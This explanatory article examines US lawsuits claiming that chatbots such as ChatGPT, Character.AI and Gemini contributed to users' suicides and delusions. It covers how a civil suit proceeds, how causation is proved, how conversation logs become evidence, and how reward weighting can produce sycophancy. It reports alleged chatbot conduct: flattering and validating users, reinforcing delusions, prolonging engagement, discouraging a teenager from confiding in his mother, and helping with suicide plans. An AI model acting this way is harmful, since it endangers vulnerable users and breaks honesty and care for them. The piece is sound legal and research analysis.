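# Linking chatbot behaviour to mental health harm: evidence, causation and the lawsuits against AI developers

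## The lawsuits and what a plaintiff has to prove

Since October 2024, families and users have sued the developers of AI chatbots in US courts, alleging that conversations with the chatbots led to suicides, delusions and other harm to mental health. Most of the suits name OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Others name Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with fictional personas, and Google, which makes the Gemini chatbot. Several families sued Google alongside Character.AI. OpenAI contests the claims. In its answer to the first suit against it, over the death of a California teenager, it argued that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions, as Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. By late October 2026, no court had found a chatbot developer liable for a user's death or injury. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take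 Their Fight* still presented OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

### Assistants and companions

A general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a chatbot that people use for almost any task, including schoolwork, computer code and questions about a rash. A companion chatbot is designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship, often with a fictional persona. Character.AI is the best-known example in the lawsuits. The definition covers use as well as design because much of the litigation concerns people who allegedly came to treat a general assistant as a friend, therapist or guide.

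Both kinds run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, using an algorithm that adjusts the network's internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment well. They then train it on example conversations, and after that on preferences. People (or other models) compare possible replies, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Raters often like agreement, so this last step can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Developers also add safeguards, which are any measures to prevent harmful replies, including training, filters, age checks and crisis referrals (replies that direct a user at risk to a hotline, a professional or a trusted person). Programmers don't write the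 individual replies. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on how little developers know about why a model produces one word rather than another, and suggests that this may fit badly with the usual legal analysis of a defective design.

The complaints also repeatedly allege two other kinds of behaviour. Delusion reinforcement means replies that confirm or elaborate on a user's fixed, false beliefs. Engagement-seeking behaviour means replies or product features that prolong use, such as discouraging a user from leaving.

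### What each stage of a civil suit establishes

A US civil suit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges facts and names the legal claims they would support. Nothing in it is evidence yet. The plaintiff's lawyers need a reasonable basis for their allegations, but they choose which lines of a conversation to quote, and the defendant has not yet replied. The words "suicide coach" in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), for example, were an allegation from a complaint filed the same day.

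The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss (in California courts, a demurrer), which asks the judge to end a claim because the alleged facts, even if true, would not justify it. Federal judges also ask whether the alleged facts are plausible. Neither side has to prove anything at this stage, so a ruling that lets a claim go forward does not establish that the allegations are true. In 2025, in the most cited ruling so far, a federal judge in Florida let most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide go forward, but did not find that the chatbot caused his death.

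The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. This is the main way for these plaintiffs to get a developer's internal tests, training records and complete conversation logs. The defendant can then ask the judge to exclude experts whose methods are unreliable and to grant summary judgment, arguing that no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff on the evidence gathered. Cases about whether a drug or chemical caused an illness often end at this stage, and there is no obvious reason why chatbot cases should differ.

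The parties can settle at any time. A settlement is a contract in which the plaintiff gives up the claim, usually for money, and the defendant usually admits nothing. The amount depends on legal costs, publicity and each side's guess about what a jury would decide, so an outsider can learn very little from it about causation. Character.AI settled, as Stan (2026) noted in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, so the evidence about its chatbot may never reach a jury.

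A verdict is a finding of fact about one plaintiff. After hearing evidence from both sides, a jury decides whether each element of a claim is more likely true than not, a standard well below what a scientist would want before announcing a cause. The trial judge or an appeal court can still overturn the verdict, and a verdict for one family does not prove that the same product injured someone else.

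### The main suits

The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law) filed Garcia's suit in October 2024 and have brought many of the later ones. They describe Garcia's suit as the first US wrongful death case against an AI company. By November 2025 they had six cases pending against Character.AI in federal courts.

The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, filed the first suit against OpenAI on 26 August 2025. *Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025) contains seven claims, and later plaintiffs have largely followed the same pattern. Four claims allege a design defect or a failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. A design defect is a flaw in a product's design, judged by what consumers expect or by weighing the product's risks against its benefits. A fifth claim is under California's unfair competition law. The last two are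 wrongful death, which compensates relatives for their own loss, and a survival action, which continues the claim the dead person could have brought.

Fortune (2025) reported that seven more suits were filed on 6 November 2025 on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs in those four cases also claim negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute counts as negligence. They rely on California's criminal ban on aiding suicide, and Zane Shamblin's parents also cite the manslaughter statute. The claims are still civil and use the criminal statutes as the standard of care.

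Two suits arise from the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, and his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut in August 2025. Police said he killed her and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in state court, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. His estate sued separately in federal court over his suicide. Daily Journal (2026) reported that the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, declined to halt that case because he had "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything in it.

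In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas sued Google over Gemini. It is the main case so far about a general assistant from a company other than OpenAI. Google has responded that Gemini referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times.

The filings then came faster. On 11 June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). She blames the chatbot's design, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. On 1 July a California man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Four weeks later, Carroll (2026) described a San Francisco suit in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*. The two suits are so similar that they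 may well be the same one, so a tally based on headlines could count one case twice.

On 14 October four more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in San Francisco, listed in Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) as Gates, Works, Hill and Habib. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the last three, says that Mariah Hill and Garrett Works suffered "AI-induced psychosis" over several months and are now recovering. A November suit alleged that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to murder him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

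| Filed | Plaintiff or case | User and age | Product | Alleged harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia | Her son, 14 | Character.AI | Suicide | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in 2025; Character.AI settled |
| 26 August 2025 | Raine | Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Suicide | In JCCP 5431; OpenAI blames misuse |
| 6 November 2025 | Shamblin | Zane Shamblin, 23 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Delusional disorder, suicide | In JCCP 5431 |
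| 6 November 2025 | Lacey | Amaurie Lacey, 17 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Delusional disorder, suicide | In JCCP 5431 |
| 6 November 2025 | Enneking | Joshua Enneking, 26 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Delusional disorder, suicide | In JCCP 5431 |
| 6 November 2025 | Fox | Joe Ceccanti, 48 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Delusional disorder, suicide | In JCCP 5431 |
| 6 November 2025 | Madden | Hannah Madden, 32 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | In JCCP 5431 |
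| 6 November 2025 | Brooks | Allan Brooks, 48 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Delusional disorder | In JCCP 5431 |
| 6 November 2025 | Irwin | Jacob Irwin, 30 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | In JCCP 5431 |
| 11 December 2025 | First County Bank, for Adams's estate | Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56 | ChatGPT | Delusions; killing of his mother, 83 | In JCCP 5431 |
| 29 December 2025 | Lyons, for Soelberg's estate | Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56 | ChatGPT | Delusions, suicide | In federal court; judge refused a stay on 13 April 2026 |
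| March 2026 | Gavalas | Jonathan Gavalas, 36 | Gemini | Delusions, suicide | No verdict; Google disputes the account |
| 11 June 2026 | Canadian mother | Her daughter | ChatGPT | Suicide | Filed in California state court |
| 1 July 2026 | California man | The plaintiff, who has bipolar disorder | ChatGPT | Delusions, suicide attempt | Filed in San Francisco |
| 14 October 2026 | Habib | Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT | Suicide | In JCCP 5431 |
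| 14 October 2026 | Hill; Works | The plaintiffs, two adults | ChatGPT | Psychosis | Expected to join JCCP 5431 |
| November 2026 | North Carolina suit | A married woman | ChatGPT | Delusions, plot to murder her husband | Filed |

The ages and harms for the eight suits of August and November 2025 come from the plaintiffs' petition to group their cases. The petition gives Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another; the table uses the age in its list of the people who died. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, cautions that a motion of this kind is "a partisan presentation".

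Some related suits are not in the table because they do not allege psychiatric harm to a user. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported. *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* brings claims on behalf of a victim of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to National Law Review, and a proposed class action concerns children's data. Nine states have also sued OpenAI, mainly over its statements about safety.

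### JCCP 5431

Most of the cases against OpenAI are now coordinated in one California proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). A Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, or JCCP, puts similar suits from different counties before a single judge, who manages evidence-gathering and shared legal questions for the whole group. The suits remain separate, and the judge does not have to try them together.

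The coordinated proceeding began with twelve cases, which Judge Stephen Murphy listed in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February. He left out a thirteenth, brought by Taylor Rose Knowlton, because he had no information that the parties had received proper notice of it, and said that the coordination trial judge could take it up later. That probably explains why Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted thirteen after the hearing on 30 January. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted twelve, while Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March an initial batch of ten. Contrary to MLex's headline, not all twelve are wrongful death suits, since Madden, Brooks and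 Irwin are alive and claim for their own injuries.

OpenAI supported coordination, while two plaintiffs, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, opposed it. Raine had filed more than two months before the next family, so he risked having to wait for the other plaintiffs. Murphy's order did pause all twelve cases until a trial judge took over, and it barred new challenges to the complaints in the meantime.

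The argument for grouping the lawsuits is that they have much in common. According to the petition that San Francisco Superior Court granted, the first eight all concern GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, and harms in or after April 2025. The plaintiffs in each object to the same features: a memory that stored intimate details, a human-like manner, sycophancy, replies that pushed users to continue the conversation, and constant availability. Their lawyers expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

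Judge Ethan Schulman now presides. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge at a July 2026 hearing that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, and that the litigation could last years. In August he appointed four co-lead counsel, a liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, and warned that he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still disputing a basic legal question that has to be settled before any trial, which is whether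 ChatGPT counts as a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law, while the families argue that its design choices are product defects.

### The five things to be shown

To win, a plaintiff has to connect a conversation with a death or an illness by proving five things: what the chatbot said, a failure in the model, general causation, specific causation and legal causation. Product liability and negligence claims both depend on these five, though these five do not correspond one to one with the elements a judge reads to a jury. A defendant who defeats any one of them generally wins. The suit over the April 2026 death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, shows what each involves.

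A plaintiff starts with the record of what was said. Mathias's father says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT, which anyone with the logs can check. The complaint's description of the replies as "dark philosophical statements" is a characterisation, and a reader would want to see what Mathias had typed just before and whether any reply contained a crisis referral.

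To show that the model failed, a plaintiff needs a standard that its replies fell below, such as the developer's own rules or a safer design that was feasible at the time. A disturbing conversation is not enough, because plenty of people discuss Stoic philosophy with a chatbot and come to no harm. Habib alleges that ChatGPT introduced existential ideas unprompted, and that after his son voiced suicidal thoughts it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The first allegation concerns the model's behaviour, while the second concerns functions that OpenAI could have built around the model, so the evidence for each would come from different sources.

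General causation is the question of whether an exposure can cause a type of harm in people at all. The usual measure is relative risk, the rate of a harm among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people. It cannot be calculated from a list of cases alone, however long. According to the plaintiffs' petition, ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly US users in August 2025. If those people died by suicide at roughly the general US rate, about 14 per 100,000 a year, about 9,500 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot contributed to none of the deaths. The existence of 33 lawsuits is therefore consistent with either a serious effect or no effect.

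Even if chatbots can cause such harm, a plaintiff must also prove specific causation, which means that the chatbot harmed one particular person. In practice, much of the argument is about other explanations. Mathias's lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the evidence supports them, it rules out some other explanations, but it does not prove that ChatGPT caused his suicide. Specific causation is harder to prove for the man with bipolar disorder, because his illness can cause delusions by itself. Soelberg's estate makes the claim most directly, alleging that the deaths would not have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT, in a complaint quoted by Courthouse News. Coordinating the cases helps least with specific causation, because the 33 plaintiffs can share experts on GPT-4o's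 training and on general causation, but each must prove what happened to one person.

Legal causation means that the law treats a factual cause as close enough to the harm to make the defendant liable. In California, the conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm, and a more than trivial contribution is enough. A defendant can argue that there was a superseding cause, a later event or act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. In a suicide case, the obvious candidate is the user's own act. OpenAI's misuse argument in Raine also attributes the harm to the user's actions.

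Under the standard of proof, a jury can find for the plaintiff even when the elements of the claim are unlikely to all be true. Suppose a jury thought five independent elements were each 70 per cent likely. If it considered them one at a time, it would find for the plaintiff, although the chance that all five were true would be 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. In real cases the elements are rarely independent, since one damning log can strengthen several of them, and lawyers have argued for decades about whether juries reason this way.

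## Establishing what the chatbot said: the conversation record

Every later step in these lawsuits depends on the conversation log, and at the start nobody has a complete version that both sides accept. The family may have a phone with some of the chats, the developer has the server records, and the public sees only the excerpts lawyers quote in their filings. To turn this material into evidence, a legal team has to preserve the account and devices, obtain the full history and the developer's internal records, put everything in chronological order, and have trained readers code each message under fixed definitions.

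### Preserving and obtaining the records

Adam Raine's parents learned what he had discussed with ChatGPT only because they searched his devices after he died, according to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* in their lawsuit against OpenAI. A family that searches this way can accidentally damage the evidence. Sending new messages can change what the chatbot has stored about the user, and closing the account can cause the company to delete its contents. Lawyers therefore usually leave the account alone, have a specialist copy the phone and computer, and write to the developer demanding that it keep everything. A company that expects a lawsuit has a legal duty to preserve relevant records, and a judge can penalise it for failing to do so.

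The visible chat history can be incomplete even if nobody has deleted anything. ChatGPT lets users edit an earlier message or ask for a different reply, which creates branches that a printout may leave out. It also offers temporary chats that don't appear in the history. Notes, searches and texts to friends on the same phone may show what the user was thinking when not talking to a chatbot.

The developer also has records that the user never sees. These include the exact version of the model behind each reply, which the model's name may not identify because developers update models without renaming them. They also include the system instructions, which are text the developer places ahead of the conversation to steer the model. Stored memories are notes about the user that the chatbot carries from one conversation to the next. The notes about Adam included his age and his description of ChatGPT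 as his "primary lifeline", according to Edelson PC. Safety flags come from automated classifiers that score how likely a message is to contain content such as self-harm. A plaintiff would also want to know whether any employee looked at the flags.

*Doe v. OpenAI* shows how hard it can be for an outsider to learn about such a flag. A woman alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her. According to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), OpenAI deactivated his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, upheld that decision on appeal, and restored the account a day later. She knew this only because he had blind-copied her on his emails to the company. OpenAI said in response to the suit that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses "in sensitive moments" with clinicians'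 help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

Doe asked the court to make OpenAI preserve and produce the man's complete chat logs and account activity records before ordinary discovery. On 13 April 2026, four days after she sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to give her lawyers copies of the logs by 17 April (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). He also ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May.

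So a court can force disclosure within days if someone may be in danger. The order is weaker support for a bereaved family, though, because it was a trial judge's temporary response to an alleged emergency, and because the logs belonged to a living man who was not a party to the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) raised his absence from the case as a problem with the suspension, which OpenAI had argued could violate his free speech rights. The same problem applies to his privacy, since he had no chance to argue against the release of his conversations.

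Judges often deal with privacy by limiting disclosure rather than refusing it. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs, and a district judge upheld her orders on 6 January 2026. National Law Review lists three safeguards that the magistrate judge considered sufficient: a sample far smaller than the tens of billions of logs available, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting how the lawyers could use the material. Removing identities makes little sense in a case about one person's death, but a de-identified sample could help a plaintiff find out how often GPT-4o gave similar replies to other users.

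In another case, a New York judge quashed a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research and work product, meaning material prepared for litigation. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records, Ruling AI Logs Are Protected* (2026) described the ruling as one of the first of its kind. This protection is unlikely to cover conversations about suicide, but it could matter for living plaintiffs who used ChatGPT to prepare their own cases.

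Heirs face an extra obstacle because the account was not theirs. Most US states have adopted some version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, under which an executor generally gets the content of a dead person's private communications only if that person consented or a court orders it. The drafters had email and social media in mind, and it is unclear whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as a communication under the act. The Raines didn't need OpenAI's help to read Adam's chats because they could get into his devices. Suzanne Adams's estate has a harder task because the account belonged to the son who killed her. FeedBagel's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations* links to a report that a plaintiff in a murder-suicide case, apparently this one, accused OpenAI of selectively withholding ChatGPT data. Once a suit is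 under way, an estate can also seek the logs through discovery, whoever owned the account.

### Raine v. OpenAI in order of time

Edelson PC begins its account in September 2024, when Adam was using ChatGPT for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By late autumn he was telling it about loneliness and being unable to feel anything, and in December he wrote that he found the thought of suicide calming when his anxiety got bad. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT was discussing methods with him by January 2025, and that he told it about four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April. After the third, he described a difficult talk with his mother, and ChatGPT allegedly replied that it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain. The lawyers also allege that it offered to help him write a suicide note, and that it answered technical questions about his preparations a few hours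 before his mother found his body on 11 April.

OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), its lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times. They said he had told it about several years of risk factors that predated his use of it, including recurring suicidal thoughts, and that he had asked people for help and been ignored. They argued that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, which they also blamed on misuse. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said the company was trying to find fault in everyone else.

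The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. The family's own lawyers quote Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury but she had said nothing. The log is good evidence that he typed these things, but much weaker evidence of when his suicidal thoughts began or what his mother saw. To decide those questions, a jury would need medical records and testimony from people who knew him.

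The dates in the complaint also need checking. The lawyers place the exchange about Adam's parents and the suicide note five days before his death in the introduction, but in the early hours of 10 April, one day before his death, in the detailed account. The difference matters because a reply sent the day before a death is easier to connect with it than one sent five days before. The server's timestamps should settle the date, as long as everyone converts them to the same time zone.

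The lawyers also allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. Elsewhere they refer to more than 650 messages a day, which is consistent with the April figure if a "chat" is one message and one reply. They connect the increase with a change OpenAI allegedly made to its behaviour rules on 12 February, but figures for January and April cannot show whether the increase began before or after that date. Anyone with the log could check this in a few minutes by counting the chats for each day.

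### What the counts measure

The public argument over *Raine* has relied heavily on four numbers.

| Count | Whose figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 | The family's | Mentions of suicide by Adam | How many separate messages, and what he meant |
| 1,275 | The family's | Mentions of suicide by ChatGPT | Whether each reply warned, referred, informed or encouraged |
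| 377 | The family's | Messages flagged for self-harm content | Who wrote them, and whether any employee saw the flag |
| More than 100 | OpenAI's | Times ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people | What he had just written, and what came next |

All four can be true at once. A reply that gives a suicide hotline number mentions suicide, so both sides could be counting the same reply. The family's lawyers stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, but chatbots tend to write much longer messages than their users, and one long answer can contain the word several times. The word count in the Habib suit is also hard to interpret, because the figure KQED reported does not separate ChatGPT's uses from Mathias's own.

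The figure of 377 flagged messages needs even more careful interpretation. According to Edelson PC, 181 of them, fewer than half, scored above 50 per cent confidence, and 23 scored above 90 per cent. The law firm Tyson & Mendes attributes all 377 to Adam, but the family's lawyers do not say who wrote them when they give the figure. If Adam wrote most of them, the count is evidence of his distress and of what OpenAI could have noticed, but it is little evidence of how ChatGPT behaved.

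It is also unclear how the lawyers obtained these scores before discovery. They attribute at least one to OpenAI's Moderation API, which the company offers to outside developers. If they ran Adam's messages through that tool after his death, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, and its internal records would be needed to establish what it detected at the time. The image he uploaded on the night he died scored 0 per cent for self-harm risk. This helps the family argue that the safeguard was poor, but makes it harder to argue that the company's systems recognised the danger in that image.

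Weekly totals of flagged messages can't show on their own whether Adam's conversations with ChatGPT changed or he was just having more of them. The family's lawyers call the pattern of escalation "unmistakable", because flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. But Adam was also using ChatGPT far more. If he sent 36 messages a day in December, roughly the "few dozen" alleged for January, two or three flags a week would be about 1 per cent of his messages. Twenty flags a week out of 300 messages a day in April would also be about 1 per cent. He could still have been getting much worse, since the alleged suicide attempts all came in March and April. He was also seeing far more of what ChatGPT wrote.

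None of the four counts gives the share of ChatGPT's replies that were harmful. At the alleged rate of 300 chats a day, ChatGPT would have sent about 3,000 replies in the first ten days of April alone. Knowing the harmful share would not decide the case, because one reply on the last night could matter more than thousands about homework. It would be more useful to find every message in which Adam expressed suicidal intent and record what ChatGPT did in its next few replies.

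Two logs could each contain 100 crisis referrals from ChatGPT but record very different behaviour. In one, ChatGPT might urge the user to call someone and then refuse to discuss methods. In the other, it might give a hotline number and answer a dangerous question two messages later. The family alleges something close to the second pattern, which their lawyers describe as "gentle suggestions to reach out for help, followed by continued engagement". They quote several examples, so if the quotations are accurate, it happened more than once. But neither these examples nor OpenAI's total number of referrals can show how often it happened.

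### Selective quotation and sealed transcripts

In the introduction to the complaint, the Raines' lawyers describe ChatGPT as pulling Adam into "a dark and hopeless place" by telling him that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". Later they quote more of the reply, which begins by acknowledging how difficult it is to share such feelings and telling him that he is not alone. The longer version reads differently, but it doesn't excuse the reply, because ChatGPT still doesn't suggest that he talk to anyone. In another exchange, they replace a whole reply with a bracketed note that ChatGPT "initially resists, providing crisis resources", then quote the next, more damaging reply in detail.

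Other people's summaries of the complaint lose further detail. Tyson & Mendes wrote that ChatGPT never recommended that Adam seek help. But the day after the family sued, Fortune (2025) had reported that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources and often did not, and the family's lawyers acknowledge such referrals in several places in the amended complaint.

A conversation's title can mislead. Doe's lawyers listed one of the man's conversations, titled "Fetal suffocation calculation", as a sign that ChatGPT was advising him on violence. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who runs The Volokh Conspiracy, inferred from the exhibits that the title probably referred to the man's theories about sleep apnea in pregnancy. Volokh admitted that he was guessing, and nobody could settle the point without reading the conversation.

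OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint used "selective portions" of Adam's chats. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the judge and the parties can read them but the public can't. At first, most people also had only excerpts of OpenAI's answer, which was not yet on the court's website when Gizmodo covered it. The company's count of more than 100 referrals is therefore as hard for an outsider to check as the family's count of 1,275 mentions.

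There are good reasons to seal a dead teenager's most private conversations, so sealing them does not mean that OpenAI has something to hide. In December 2025, however, the company said that the family wanted only a select portion sealed, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision. The family's willingness to make most of the log public suggests they do not expect it to hurt their case, though they may have other reasons.

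### Coding the messages

Trained readers can answer questions that can't be answered by counting words. They sort each message into categories, or codes, that they defined in advance. In *Raine*, one code might cover crisis referrals and another replies that discourage the user from telling someone. At least two people should code the same messages independently, ideally without knowing which side is paying them. They also need the whole log or a random sample of it, because even if they coded a lawyer's chosen passages perfectly, their results would describe only those passages.

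Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, applied this approach to 391,562 messages from 19 people. The users or their relatives had shared the logs because they believed the chatbot had caused psychological harm. The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, began with 53 codes and cut them to 28 over several rounds of trial coding. The codes cover sycophancy, romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, mental health, and self-harm or violence. Each has a written definition and examples of messages that do and do not fit.

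There were too many messages to code by hand, so the researchers used a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash. It scored how well a code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, but codes about harm required at least 9.

The researchers then tested the model against their own judgement on 560 messages, with three of them coding each one. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement one would expect from chance:

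κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The humans scored 0.613 among themselves, on a version of kappa for several raters, and the model scored 0.566 against the human majority. The model agreed with that majority on 77.9 per cent of the messages, which implies an expected chance agreement of about 49 per cent. Its kappa was only 0.08 for the code that covers a chatbot misstating its own abilities. Moore and colleagues recommend the tool only for broad statistics or as a first filter before humans read the messages, so a lawyer who wanted to tell a jury what one particular reply meant would need people to read it.

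Two of the researchers read every message the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicide labels but only 82 of the 133 violence labels, so 38 per cent of the violence labels were wrong. This check can't find messages the model missed, so the true totals may be higher.

After the 69 suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2 per cent of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. These categories can overlap. The same calculation for Adam Raine's log would be far more informative than any of the four counts, because it would show how the chatbot responded to what he wrote. The results for violent messages are less clear, because the researchers give two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 33.3 per cent and 17 per cent. The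 lower figure may be a slip, since they also report that it discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent of cases.

The researchers found sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages, but their definition is broad. It includes restating what the user has said, which happened in 36.3 per cent of messages and which therapists also do. More worryingly, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of messages. It presented itself as sentient in 21.2 per cent. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to write and receive them.

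How the researchers chose their participants limits what can be concluded from these percentages. They recruited through a survey about harm from chatbots, a support group called the Human Line Project, and referrals from journalists. All 19 logs contained delusions because the researchers excluded any that showed no evidence of them, so the study can't show how common such conversations are. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show that the chatbots flattered these users more than other users. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, but the researchers could not identify which model nine of the participants had used, which is one reason plaintiffs need the developer's records.

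In the study's acknowledgements, the researchers thank Allan Brooks, one of the plaintiffs suing OpenAI, for helping to connect them with participants, and they disclose a gift and computing credits from OpenAI. A lawyer cross-examining an expert who relied on the study would probably also bring up these facts, though neither makes the coding wrong.

Even perfect coding would not show whether the replies changed what the user believed. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) contrasts two explanations for these conversations. The user and the chatbot may reinforce each other's false statements, or the user's delusions may develop in much the same way whatever the chatbot replies. Replies that seem to encourage a delusion don't show which explanation is right, because they would have to make it worse than other replies would have, and contradicting the person, the obvious alternative, often doesn't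 work either. The paper proposes fitting statistical models of both explanations to real logs. If the chatbot influences the user, its replies should help predict the user's next messages better than the user's earlier messages do alone. This analysis needs a complete log in the right order, since a missing reply or a wrong timestamp could make the user's delusion seem to come before the reply that encouraged it.

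## Identifying the failure and tracing it to training and design

Nobody can tell from a chat log alone, even a complete one, why a model wrote a harmful reply. The cause could be training that rewarded agreement, a safeguard that stopped working after several hundred messages, or a fictional character whose clingy personality another user had written. The developer's share of the blame would differ in each case. The plaintiffs mostly allege four failures: sycophancy, safeguards that weaken in long conversations, engagement-seeking behaviour, and human-like personas that foster attachment. OpenAI has publicly acknowledged versions of the first two. The claims about engagement and personas depend more on inference, at least for general assistants such as ChatGPT, because the dispute is mainly about what the company intended.

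### How training on approval can favour validation

The last stage of training, called reinforcement learning, makes highly rated replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several ratings, or reward signals, for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. OpenAI also decides how much each signal counts.

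Those weights can decide whether training favours candour or flattery. Suppose a student asks whether to leave college to work on a theory of physics that came to him last week. There are only two signals, quality (q) and user approval (a), and w is the weight on approval:

reward = (1 − w) × q + w × a

In a simple example, a candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The overall score is a weighted average, with a weight of w on approval and 1 − w on quality. If w is 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If w is 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.60. The flattering reply wins whenever w is above two sevenths, or about 0.29, even if nobody asks for flattery and although the candid reply still scores higher for quality.

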